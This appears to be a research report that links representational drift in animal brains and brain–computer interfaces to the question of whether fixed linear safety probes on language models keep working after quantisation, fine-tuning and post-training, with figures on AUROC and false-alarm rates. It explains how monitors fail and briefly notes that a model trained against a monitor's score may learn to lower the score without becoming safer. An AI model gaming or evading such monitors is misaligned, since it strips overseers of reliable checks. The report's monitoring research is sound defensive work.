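However, above-chance accuracy is a low standard, because the mouse makes the correct turn on more than 90% of trials. Driscoll and colleagues thought higher accuracy would probably require a readout that changes with the code. The alignment of 0.15 between drift and the position code suggests the same. Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, also note that a growing number of studies find drift in directions that carry information as well as in those that do not.

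Defenders of the null-space explanation can reasonably reply that the directions that carry the most information about the maze in a sample of about 100 cells need not be the directions that another brain area reads. Rule and colleagues acknowledge that a decoder fitted on one day could miss a stable set of directions that brain areas use to communicate. They also could not exclude a group of stable cells outside their sample.

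#### Stable structure beneath changing cells

The activity of a large population of neurons often follows a small number of underlying signals. If 100 cells each respond to some mixture of a mouse's position and speed, their joint activity stays close to a two-dimensional surface within the 100-dimensional space. Each cell's mixture could change while the two signals still follow the same course on every run. Gallego and colleagues (2020) argue for this kind of stability in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*. Rule and O'Leary similarly describe drifting codes as having a coarse geometry that appears to stay the same while the way it is spread across the cells keeps changing.

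This kind of stability doesn't by itself keep a fixed readout working. A downstream neuron has one weight for each cell that connects to it, and if the cells change their mixtures, those weights no longer separate position from speed unless the changes are in directions the readout ignores, as in the null-space explanation. A stable underlying structure does make the readout easier to repair. Once a circuit has found the new surface, it only has to learn how the two dimensions correspond to the old two, instead of learning 100 weights from scratch.

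Godin and Thivierge modelled such a readout with two learning rules. One tracks the main directions of activity without a teaching signal, and the other learns the output weights within those few dimensions. In simulations, the readout stayed accurate as the directions moved, with smaller weight changes than a standard method needed. But the second rule still required an error signal, so the model adapts to drift rather than avoiding it.

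#### Changes in excitability

A neuron's excitability is how readily a given input activates it. Excitability rises and falls over hours and days for many reasons, including changes in the cell's proteins. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, argue that these fluctuations could produce much of the observed drift even if all synaptic weights, including those of the readout, stay fixed. The paper is a preprint based on simulations.

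Their explanation relies on cells that inhibit one another. In the simulated network, each cell becomes active when the readout's estimate is too far off in a particular direction. Its activity corrects the estimate and inhibits neighbouring cells that would have made a similar correction. If one cell becomes less excitable, its neighbours receive less inhibition and make some of the corrections it used to make. To an experimenter, the cell seems to have dropped out of the code and its neighbours' preferences seem to have shifted towards its old one. Yet the estimate hardly changes, because the error grows only a little larger before a neighbour corrects it.

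Haimerl and Machens tested this in a network of 2,592 cells that encoded small images. They let the cells' excitability vary from day to day and compared three ways of reading the network:

- The network's own readout, with the same weights throughout, reconstructed the images equally well on every day.
- A decoder fitted to a sample of the cells on the first day got substantially worse over the following days.
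- A single decoder fitted to data from many days came close to the best accuracy that a decoder fitted afresh each day could reach.

The first-day decoder failed because it was fitted to the preferences the cells happened to show that day. A cell that was silent then contributed nothing to the fit, and its neighbours received weights that suited their temporary preferences. Data from many days included each cell in many states, so the fitted weights came closer to those the network uses.

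This explanation seriously challenges the case for co-adaptation. The main evidence that readouts must change is that an experimenter's decoder becomes less accurate over time, but here that happens even though nothing downstream has changed. Under this explanation, we would also expect the nearly adequate multi-day decoders that Rule and colleagues found in mice.

Other evidence fits it less well. As more days are added, the accuracy of a multi-day decoder should eventually stop falling if cells only fluctuate around fixed weights, but should keep falling if the synapses themselves drift. In the mouse data it fell over the two weeks available, which is too short a period to tell whether it would have levelled off. The model also limits how far a cell's preference can move, because its neighbours can pull it only so far from the direction set by its synapses. Haimerl and Machens point out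 that this limit distinguishes their explanation from drifting synapses, which would eventually let preferences end up anywhere. The limit matches published data on the motor and visual cortex. In the parietal cortex, however, some cells jump from one preferred location to a quite different one, which may require changes in synapses or in some input that the researchers did not measure.

### Areas that hardly drift

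Drift varies in strength across the brain. Driscoll and colleagues' review of earlier work found that codes in the sensory cortex were generally stable over the periods studied, while those in the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, changed the most. The motor cortex was more controversial, with many studies finding stable activity and some finding subtle shifts over days. Rule and colleagues cite Gallego and colleagues as evidence that primary sensory and motor areas can be remarkably stable, and Rule and O'Leary add the striatum, a deeper structure involved in movement, to these areas.

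Rule and O'Leary suggest that this pattern arises because cells near the edges of the nervous system communicate directly with sense organs and muscles, so their activity must keep a consistent relation to signals in the outside world. A muscle cannot adapt to a new code the way a circuit in the cortex might. Driscoll and colleagues similarly suggest that areas close to sensation and movement need stability, while areas that form associations benefit from flexibility.

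This weakens any general claim that neural codes drift and their readouts adapt to follow, because in some areas the code appears to be stable. But a stable motor area still has to receive usable signals from a parietal area whose cells keep changing, which is the problem co-adaptation would solve. Either connections somewhere between the two areas adjust, or the signals that matter do not change.

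### What depends on the answer

The explanations all predict the same stable behaviour, but they differ on whether a fixed external readout would keep working.

| Explanation | Do downstream weights have to change? | What happens to a fixed readout |
|---|---|---|
| Co-adaptation | Yes | It fails in the end, however carefully someone chose it |
| Drift in unused directions | No | It survives if it avoids the directions in which the code drifts |
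| Stable structure beneath changing cells | Yes, unless the changes avoid the readout's directions | It fails until someone realigns it |
| Changes in excitability | No | A fit to one day fails, but a fit to many days does nearly as well as possible |

If behaviour is stable because the part of the code that matters does not change, a fixed readout fails only when its weights are poorly chosen. A readout that used the same directions as the brain's own circuits would work for as long as they do. But if those circuits keep behaviour stable by continuing to learn, any fixed readout will eventually fail.

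Recordings from the parietal cortex suggest that the brain combines invariance with downstream adjustment, and that the balance depends on the timescale. Over a week or two, well-chosen fixed weights lose little accuracy, so some kind of invariance seems to account for most of the stability. Over months, Rule and colleagues expect the code to change completely, so some downstream adjustment seems hard to avoid. They extrapolate this from recordings that lasted a few weeks at most and covered a small fraction of the cells.

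The evidence for the first premise is also more direct than the evidence for the second. Researchers measured the changes in the cells, the steady behaviour of the mice and the decline of the fitted decoders. In all of these studies, however, the downstream neuron was simulated as a set of weights. The figures of 10% a day and 12–25% per session describe what such a neuron would need to do, and nobody observed a synapse in these mice doing it. Co-adaptation is inferred from the fact that the mice needed the area, its code changed and their performance did not suffer.

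A more direct test, which Micou and O'Leary call for, would be to record a drifting population and the circuit that reads it at the same time. If the readout's response to a given pattern of activity changed over the weeks in step with the drift, that would be evidence of co-adaptation. If both the response and the behaviour stayed the same, the part of the code that the readout uses must have been stable.

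## What makes a readout co-adapt: its place or its training

This report has so far distinguished readouts inside a system, which can follow a changing code, from probes outside it, which cannot. But a later layer or a downstream neuron differs from a probe in more than its location. It usually receives an error signal, it keeps updating while the code changes, and its failures hurt the system's performance, for example by reducing accuracy or reward.

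A readout can have some of these properties without the others. An engineer who refits a probe every night gives it an error signal and regular updates, but the model's loss doesn't rise when the probe is wrong. If a company freezes a model's last layer during fine-tuning, that layer stops updating, but the model's loss still rises whenever the layer misreads the code. An error signal and regular updates let the readout follow changes in the code. When the readout's failures hurt the system's performance, that puts pressure on the rest of the system to keep the code readable.

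### One step of training

A later layer gets all of this from backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight in a network contributed to the error. Take a two-layer network with the input x = 1 and first-layer weights W₁ = (1, 1), so that the code is h = (1, 1). With W₂ = (2, 1), the output is 3, which is the correct answer. Now suppose that training on some other example changes the first layer, and the code becomes (1, 0.5). The output falls to 2.5, so the error is e = 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. With the loss e²/2 and a learning rate η, the next step of training is

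new W₂ = W₂ − η e h

new W₁ = W₁ − η e x W₂

With η = 0.1, W₂ becomes (2.05, 1.025) and the code becomes (1.1, 0.55). The output rises to about 2.82, so one step removes more than half of the error.

The second layer's rule contains the error, and both layers change in the same step. The first layer's rule also contains W₂, so the code moves in the direction that the second layer reads. A probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0.5 appears in neither rule. Its score was 0.5 for the original code and 1.0 after the disturbance, and the training step moves it to 1.05. If training continues in small steps, the network's output returns to 3, but the code ends near (1.15, 0.58) and the probe's score ends near 1.08, further from its original 0.5 than it was before the retraining.

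In this small network, training either the first layer or W₂ alone could have made the repair. Training would move the code to (1.2, 0.6) if W₂ were frozen, or move W₂ to (2.4, 1.2) if the first layer were frozen. Either change gives an output of 3.

Training can also move the code when there is no disturbance to repair. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analysed a linear network that keeps learning from a stream of examples. The randomness of the examples pushes the weights in every direction. Later steps correct changes that raise the loss, so those changes stay small, but changes from one equally good solution to another add up like a random walk. This partly answers the earlier doubt about whether training ever makes such changes, because the idealised gradient descent that rules them out has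 no noise.

They also found that the code for a stimulus drifted more slowly the more often the network encountered it. If large language models behaved the same way, the codes that monitors depend on would be among the faster to drift, because harmful prompts are presumably rare in most training data. But the network had only two linear layers, so the finding is weak evidence about large language models.

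### Retraining the upper layers alone

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the upper part of a network can learn to read a code that no longer changes. The researchers trained an eight-layer image classifier on 500 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then froze its first few layers, reset the layers above to random weights, and retrained those upper layers on the same images. The original upper layers had reached 62.5% accuracy with this same code, so at least one set of weights could read it well.

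With one or two frozen layers, the new upper layers did as well as the old ones. Freezing more layers lowered accuracy, most when the cut came after layer 4 or 5, but accuracy was nearly back to normal when the cut came after layer 6 or 7. The drop disappeared if the lower layers could learn too. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had developed features that depended on one another, and that the upper layers could not relearn their part alone.

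The new upper layers were inside the network, received errors, updated constantly and determined the network's loss. They still fell short, because the code could not change to suit them. But they had to start from random weights, which is harder than following a gradual change, and there were few runs for each layer because each network took 9.5 days to train. The result is also fairly reassuring about refitting a linear probe, which has only one layer, since training had little trouble when only one or two layers had to be relearned.

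*Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations* (2020) connects the lower part of one network to the upper part of another. Even with training meant to make the parts compatible, accuracy fell slightly as the point where they were joined moved up, and then considerably in the late layers. The paper suggests this is because late features are highly specific to the network that learned them. So the late layers are the hardest to exchange, although the middle layers may be the hardest to relearn from scratch.

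### An output head that no longer trains

Continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, tests whether being inside the network is enough to keep a readout accurate after its own training stops. The tasks often share most of the network, but each has its own final layer, called a head. While the network learns a later task, the loss does not include the old heads, so their mistakes do not increase it. The old heads also receive no error signal, and their weights stay the same.

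In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) divided 100 classes of small images into ten tasks of ten classes each. After learning the first task, the network classified that task's images with 82.2% accuracy. After all ten tasks, the accuracy of the first task's original output head had fallen to 20.8%, when guessing would give 10%. The researchers then fitted a new linear classifier to the changed network, using the first task's training images, and it reached 64.8%.

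Refitting therefore recovered 44 of the 61 percentage points that the head had lost, so most of the apparent forgetting was a mismatch between the head and the code. The remaining 17 points reflect information that a linear readout could no longer find, so the change in the code was not drift in the strict sense. A network four times as wide kept more of the information, and its refitted classifier reached 70.5%. Its old head reached only 21.2%, hardly better than the old head in the smaller network.

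When the researchers mixed stored images from earlier tasks into the training, the first head did much better, ending at 52.1% accuracy with 5 images per class and 61.3% with 20. This replay again produces errors that update the old head, and it also penalizes the shared layers for representations that the head misclassifies. The final accuracy doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changes in the head and how much from changes in the shared layers.

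In a second experiment, with only two tasks, the code changed a lot but kept most of its information. After the network trained on the second task, its accuracy on the first fell from about 85% to 64%. A refitted classifier on the last block of layers lost only 5.7 points, and one on the first block lost nothing. Yet the last block's code before and after the second task scored only 0.22 out of 1 on a standard similarity measure that ignores rotations and overall changes of scale. A developer couldn't tell from that score whether the information was gone or had only moved.

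Later work has divided the loss in a similar way. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), old-task probes lost accuracy after further training, and a linear translation of the new features restored most of it. Some of the loss remained for every training method but one, so a linear mismatch did not fully explain it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines unlearning, in which developers train a network to stop recognising a class. This training actively pushes the output away from information that the representation still contains, so the output can stop naming the class while a newly fitted linear head still recovers it.

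### A fixed decoder that the brain learns to use

The opposite case is a readout outside the system that never changes and still becomes more accurate. A brain–computer interface turns recorded neural activity into commands for a device, such as a cursor on a screen. Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, recorded from the motor cortex of two macaques while the animals moved an arm towards targets. They fitted a linear decoder to estimate shoulder and elbow angles from this activity. Then they restrained the arm and let the decoder's output move the cursor. The monkeys could always see the cursor and received a drink when it reached the target.

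The decoder stayed the same for up to 19 days. It used 15 neurons in one monkey and 10 in the other, which the researchers chose because the electrodes recorded them reliably from day to day. Both monkeys improved with practice. In the longest experiment, performance levelled off after day 8, and the monkey could soon steer accurately from the start of each session. The neurons' preferred directions (the cursor directions for which they were most active) changed during learning, but from day 9 to day 19, 14 of the 15 neurons' preferred directions showed no significant change.

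Several further tests suggest that the monkeys had learned this particular decoder and not just how to use decoders in general:

- The researchers shuffled a decoder's weights among the neurons, so that it could no longer predict arm movements. After several days of practice, the monkey completed about 94% of trials with it.
- They replaced a familiar decoder with one fitted on another day, which worked about as well on arm movements but had slightly different weights. Performance dropped, and it recovered quickly when the old decoder returned.
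- They refitted the decoder every day. Performance varied more, and the neurons' preferences did not settle during the experiment.
- They had one monkey practise with an old and a new decoder each day. By the fourth day it succeeded on more than 97% of trials with either, and 9 of its 15 neurons had different preferences under the two.

The decoder received no error signal and could not update. But when it failed, the monkey could see the failure and missed a reward. The brain therefore adapted to the decoder, as the weights before W₂ do in the small network above when W₂ is frozen.

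Lebedev (2017), a commentary on the paper that is also titled *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, accepts that the monkeys learned to use a fixed decoder but doubts the original paper's account of what their neurons did. If a decoder moves the cursor to the right whenever a certain neuron fires, that neuron will appear to prefer rightward movement even if its firing means nothing. The apparent preferences therefore depend partly on the decoder's weights and on correlations between neurons. Lebedev adds that the monkeys may have pressed against the arm restraint, and that the original paper presents no muscle recordings to rule this out. These objections weaken the claim about a stable neural map but matter less here, because even a monkey that pressed on the restraint would have been changing its neural activity to suit a fixed readout.

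*De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba, 2022) compared fixed and adapting readouts in 21 people, who tried to move an image on a screen by imagining movements while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. One group used a fixed classifier based on the normal signal for hand movement. Another used a fixed classifier based on an unnatural signal and had to discover how to move a virtual tail. For the third group, the researchers refitted the classifier after every block of 20 trials.

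Scores rose in all three groups between the early and late blocks. With the fixed classifiers, the participants' brain activity shifted towards the patterns that the classifier required. With the refitted classifier, the researchers detected no such shift, and they attribute the improvement mainly to the classifier. They could easily have missed a small shift, since each group had only seven people and less than two hours of practice. But the results are what one would expect if most of the improvement comes from whichever side, participant or classifier, is free to adapt and has a reason to.

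### When feedback is not enough

A fixed decoder can lose accuracy even when its errors hinder the person using it. In *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024) followed two people with paralysed limbs who steered a cursor through fixed decoders, with the cursor visible throughout. They measured the angle between the direction to the target and the direction in which the cursor moved, which would average 90° if the cursor moved at random. For one participant, this error was 26.8° over the first three months and 88.4° in the later sessions, when almost no control remained. For the other, it rose from 39.6° to 58.8° within a month.

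The recordings may be part of the explanation. Electrodes can shift slightly or degrade, and the surrounding tissue can react to them, so the decoder receives signals from different cells or loses some signals altogether. Ganguly and Carmena avoided much of this problem by choosing neurons with stable recordings. The monkeys also practiced with their decoder daily, while the participant whose control almost vanished had 15 sessions in 142 days, which left long gaps in which the signals could change without feedback.

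The feedback has to be informative enough for co-adaptation. In *Stability of motor representations after paralysis*, a classifier predicted which finger a participant was trying to move, and she learned its prediction only afterwards. She knew which fingers it tended to confuse, but her neural patterns for them did not move further apart over the weeks. The paper contrasts this with earlier studies in which people received continuous feedback and learned to adapt to altered decoders.

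A brain also cannot learn to work with every decoder. Iwama and colleagues cite work in which monkeys could produce new activity within the patterns their neurons normally form together, but not outside them. Similarly, Godin and Thivierge found that abruptly changing a simulated network's decoder did little harm if the change stayed within the network's usual patterns, and much more if it did not.

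Updating the decoder as well can help or hurt, depending on how it is done. The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that completely retraining the decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, while adjusting it occasionally lets the user develop about as much skill as with a fixed decoder. In models, the user and decoder can also become unstable together if their learning rates are badly matched. Inverse reports a consistent result from a trial with one paralysed person. When the decoder's weights carried over from day to day, the person eventually gained control without recalibration, but control got worse when the researchers reset the weights daily.

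A decoder can also last without adaptation if the signals it reads stay stable. In *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface*, the signals from the electrodes on the surface of the brain remained stable, so the same decoder still worked after a gap of two months with little or no learning.

### The third premise restated

A readout stays accurate through a change if it, or the code it reads, is under enough pressure to keep the two matched. This is more accurate than the third premise, which was that an external probe does not change. That premise is true of most probes, but it omits that the code may change to suit them, and it implies that internal readouts stay accurate. The old task head went stale even though it is inside the network. The monkeys' decoder became more accurate, although it was outside the brain. The word "enough" allows for the failures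 above, in which the feedback was too coarse or the signal may have changed in ways that no learning could correct.

| Readout | Location | What adapts to keep the match |
|---|---|---|
| Later layer during ordinary training | Inside | Both the layer and the code |
| New upper layers above frozen ones | Inside | The readout only |
| Old task head during later tasks | Inside | Neither |
| Fixed decoder with live feedback | Outside | The code only |
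| Decoder refitted after every block | Outside | Mainly the readout |
| Ordinary fixed monitor | Outside | Neither |

An ordinary monitor therefore has the same problem as the old task head. It gets no error signal because nobody labels the prompts it scores in normal use. It could follow a slow drift without labels, as Hebbian and homeostatic mechanisms might in the brain, but developers don't usually build monitors that way. Training doesn't adapt the model to the monitor either, because the monitor's score is not part of the training loss. Developers can add the score to the loss, but the model may then learn to lower the score without becoming any safer.

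A passive monitor may still benefit from the way other readouts constrain the code. In the worked example, a probe with weights (2, 1) and no constant starts out reading the same direction as the second layer. Its score falls from 3 to 2.5 when the code changes, then rises to about 2.88 as training repairs the network's output. The probe with weights (1, −1) gets worse during the same repair. How long a fixed probe keeps working could therefore depend on how closely its direction matches those the model's later layers use.

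## What happens to fixed probes when a language model is updated

Probes already help to guard products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their findings informed the misuse monitors Google has deployed on public versions of Gemini, its main language model. The probes in their experiments are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge each prompt. The researchers set each threshold on a validation set and gave the most weight to false alarms.

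Their tests changed the inputs and found, for example, that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. An update changes the model itself. Shire and Kim cite the Gemini work, but they assume for their own study that the probe stays in place when the model is replaced. The experiments in this section therefore show what a developer would risk by keeping the same probe after an update, not that Google does so.

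### Compression and fine-tuning

Developers often change a finished model in one of two ways. *Quantisation* stores its numbers in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Fine-tuning trains it further, often by *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. An engineer can keep this correction separate or merge it into the weights. *QLoRA* quantises the model first and then trains the correction.

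Duan tested both kinds of update on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Four monitors were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse, as distinct from harmless ones that sound similar. For each monitor, Duan fitted linear probes to the original model at six layers, using five different samples of the training examples. Duan then applied the probes unchanged after each of twelve updates. Some compressed versions of Gemma were not publicly available, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations, or cells. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a probe with a final AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

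| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning holds for any cut-off Duan could have chosen between 0.03 and 0.07. Across that range, fewer than 7% of the quantisation cells had a big drop, compared with more than 35% for each kind of fine-tuning. However, the 2,520 cells share models, layers and test prompts, so they provide less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would. Separate and merged corrections damaged the same probes by almost the same amount, which suggests that the change in the weights causes the damage, rather than how the engineer runs the model.

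Quantisation methods, unlike fine-tuning, are designed to preserve the model's original computation. In practice this also kept the activations close to their old values, which is probably why the probes kept working after quantisation.

Duan's labels describe the prompt, for example whether it contains somebody's address, so they stay correct however the update changes the model's behaviour. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In at least half of these cells, then, nearly all the information the old probe had lost was still available to a linear probe, but along a different direction. The median doesn't measure how bad the worst cases were, and 42 cells are a small part of the benchmark.

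Other fine-tuning experiments found both smaller and larger losses. Shire and Kim trained Mistral-7B with LoRA on three sets of examples and measured a median change of about −0.009, a quarter of Duan's. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports average losses of 5 to 10 percentage points across layers in its refusal experiments with Qwen models. The experiments differ in model, data, task and amount of training, and Shire and Kim do not explain the difference in results.

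### The property that the probe reads

In Duan's benchmark, the same updates harmed some monitors much more than others.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Approximate loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 31% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 12% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 12% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8% |

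The monitors that started out most accurate had the fewest big drops, and part of this pattern comes from the AUROC scale itself. If scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the gap between the two class means in standard deviations. Suppose an update removes a fifth of this gap. A probe at 0.848 falls to about 0.79, which counts as a big drop, while a probe at 0.993 falls only to 0.975. The last column of the table uses the same formula to convert Duan's medians into a loss of d. By this rough measure, the monitors for harmful requests and high-stakes situations suffered about equally, and only the privacy monitor stands out.

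Duan offers two possible reasons for this. The privacy monitor has to detect a small detail in otherwise similar texts, and a model may represent such details along directions in which its activations vary little, which fine-tuning can displace more easily. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to rewrite text without personal information, so it may have changed exactly what the probe was reading. But changing a behaviour need not make the related probe stale, since other fine-tuning in the benchmark retrained the models' refusals and barely affected the refusal monitor. The high-stakes examples were synthetic. The refusal monitor had the smallest test set, so its low failure rate is the least precise of the four.

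A larger change comes from post-training, which turns a *base model*, trained only to predict text, into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared models before and after post-training. They computed a direction that separates true statements from false ones by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. This direction was very similar before and after post-training. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe built from the base model's direction also worked on the post-trained versions. On six test sets, its accuracy was between 2.3 percentage points lower and 3.8 points higher than that of a probe built on the post-trained version itself.

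Du and colleagues got a different result for refusal. The base model's refusal direction had little in common with the finished assistant's. When they added the assistant's own direction to its activations on harmless requests, it refused all of them, but it refused only 8% when they added the base model's direction instead. In an intermediate version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, the base model's direction still caused refusals 85% of the time.

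This experiment measured something different from Duan's, so its result may not conflict with Duan's stable refusal monitor. Du and colleagues tested whether a direction *causes* refusal, while a probe only needs a direction that *separates* two kinds of prompt. Duan also started from models that had already learned to refuse, whereas Du and colleagues' base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the assistant. Their result doesn't show that a refusal probe fitted before post-training would fail, but it is a good reason to check any such probe.

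### Large rotations with little loss

Tsatsos also studied the step from a base model to a finished one, and included a heavier form of training called *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on text written by a stronger one. The distilled models in this study were trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. Tsatsos transferred a probe for unsafe requests from each of four base models to a distilled model and to an instruction-tuned assistant.

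The prompts came from XSTest, which Duan also used for the refusal monitor. It contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests and deliberately uses alarming words in both. For example, it includes "How can I kill a Python process?" and a question about killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt missing from its training set. He also found the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in the old and new models, and measured the angle between the two directions.

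| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUROC on base model | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 35° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Assistant | 34° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Assistant | 24° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
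| Qwen2.5-14B | Assistant | 17° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 31° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Assistant | 17° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probe's AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change. Distillation rotated the safety direction and directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", by similar amounts.

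The losses were small partly because the probe was insensitive to part of the rotation. Under the normal model used earlier, rotations of this size would leave an old probe with 82% to 86% of the separation available in the distilled model. The old probes kept 88% to 98%, which suggests that the safety direction turned partly towards directions to which they gave little weight.

The other reason is that the successors were easier to read. A newly fitted probe did better on every successor than the old probe did on the base model. For example, the old probe for Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.027 higher on the assistant than on the base model, but a new probe would have scored another 0.025 higher. So a probe can miss some of the signal available in the new model and still match its earlier score, and a developer who compares only those two scores would not notice.

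The results are somewhat uncertain because the probes were trained on only 450 prompts and the test groups shared most of their training data. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reported interval reaches a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow. A second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, gave similar results, with changes between −0.015 and +0.053.

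### Why Duan found more damage

Distillation on 800,000 examples harmed probes less than Duan's much lighter fine-tuning did, partly because Tsatsos tested only one property, unsafe requests in XSTest, and Duan's probes were also stable on those prompts. Tsatsos's results might have been much worse if he had tested probes for personal information.

The measured effect of an update also depends on which layer is probed. Duan reported results for six fixed layers, while Tsatsos picked the layer that best separated the classes in the base model. Shire and Kim picked theirs in a similar way, and at those layers AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in their main comparison. At other layers it fell by as much as 0.106, and by as much as 0.157 when they used probes with a weaker penalty on large weights. Published results depend on such choices even for the same update. When Qwen2.5-7B was updated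 from its base version to its assistant version, Das and Fioretto (2026) found lower accuracy at most layers, while Shire and Kim found almost no change in AUROC at their chosen layer.

Averages can also hide failures that a count of cells reveals. Duan's typical LoRA cell lost less than 0.04, but some combinations of monitor and layer collapsed repeatedly under different kinds of fine-tuning. A developer who uses a single probe at a good layer might therefore do better than Duan's 43% suggests, though one who uses many probes for different properties will probably have a few bad ones.

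### How much the probe gets from the wording

A probe might also survive an update because it mostly detects alarming vocabulary. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Sense of Security*, found that simple word-count classifiers could match probes for malicious inputs. A model has to keep track of the words in its input however much its other representations change, so a vocabulary-based probe might keep working after an update. But its survival would be weak evidence that a probe for something deeper than vocabulary would also survive.

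Tsatsos checked this with a classifier that used only the text of the prompt, mostly as short sequences of letters. On XSTest it reached an AUROC of 0.728, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931, so the probes were using more than the wording. On OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts were built differently, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The Llama probe scored lowest, only 0.03 above the text classifier. This probe kept its accuracy after distillation, but that result therefore says little about how well a model preserves a representation of harm.

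It is less clear that probes last longer in general when they rely on wording. Duan's privacy monitor targeted surface features of the text, such as phone numbers and addresses, and it was the most fragile of the four. None of these experiments compared a probe that depends heavily on wording with one that doesn't, using the same property and the same update.

### False alarms at a fixed threshold

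The results so far concern AUROC, but Shire and Kim also measured what happens when a developer leaves a monitor's threshold unchanged after an update. They set each threshold so that about 1% of benign prompts triggered an alarm, then applied the same probe and threshold to the model's next public version. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two sets of prompts, which gave 18 cells.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cells and fell by more than half in one. None of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC. The table shows five examples before and after the update.

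| Update | False-alarm rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to assistant | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71%, 90% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, next stage of post-training | 1.05 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
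| Mistral-7B assistant, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The first row is the update mentioned earlier, after which false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of benign prompts. (The table's ratio is slightly higher because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.) The monitor also caught twice as many harmful prompts, because the update raised scores for both benign and harmful prompts. Detection rose in all ten cells with more false alarms.

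In the last row, the scores moved the other way. The updated monitor caught half as many harmful prompts as before, and false alarms fell almost to zero. Only one cell failed in this direction, too few to estimate how often this happens.

Shifts and stretches of the scores, like those in the earlier examples, explain most of these changes. Shire and Kim registered their predictions for a second group of cells in advance. Using only the new mean and spread of the benign scores, they calculated the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of those cells. The shift in the mean alone was enough in 73%, so a developer who corrected only for the shift would leave some monitors with the wrong rate.

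*Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, describes something similar in individual concepts. They studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a large set of such concepts, called features. The features found in a base model remained relevant after fine-tuning, but their activation patterns changed. A probe that adds up many of these features could still rank inputs in the same order while giving them higher or lower scores than before.

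### Which updates move the threshold

Ten of Shire and Kim's 18 cells begin with a base model, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled in nine of them. In the other eight, the model had already been through at least part of its post-training, and the rate doubled in one, fell sharply in one and stayed within a factor of two in six. This suggests that the first steps of post-training disturb a monitor more than later ones. *The base case*, an anonymous submission still under review in October 2026, reports the same pattern for OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. There too, probes kept their ranking while the false-alarm rate drifted from the 5% for which the threshold was set. In a second submission under review, which followed probes through the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, most of the gap between old and refitted probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

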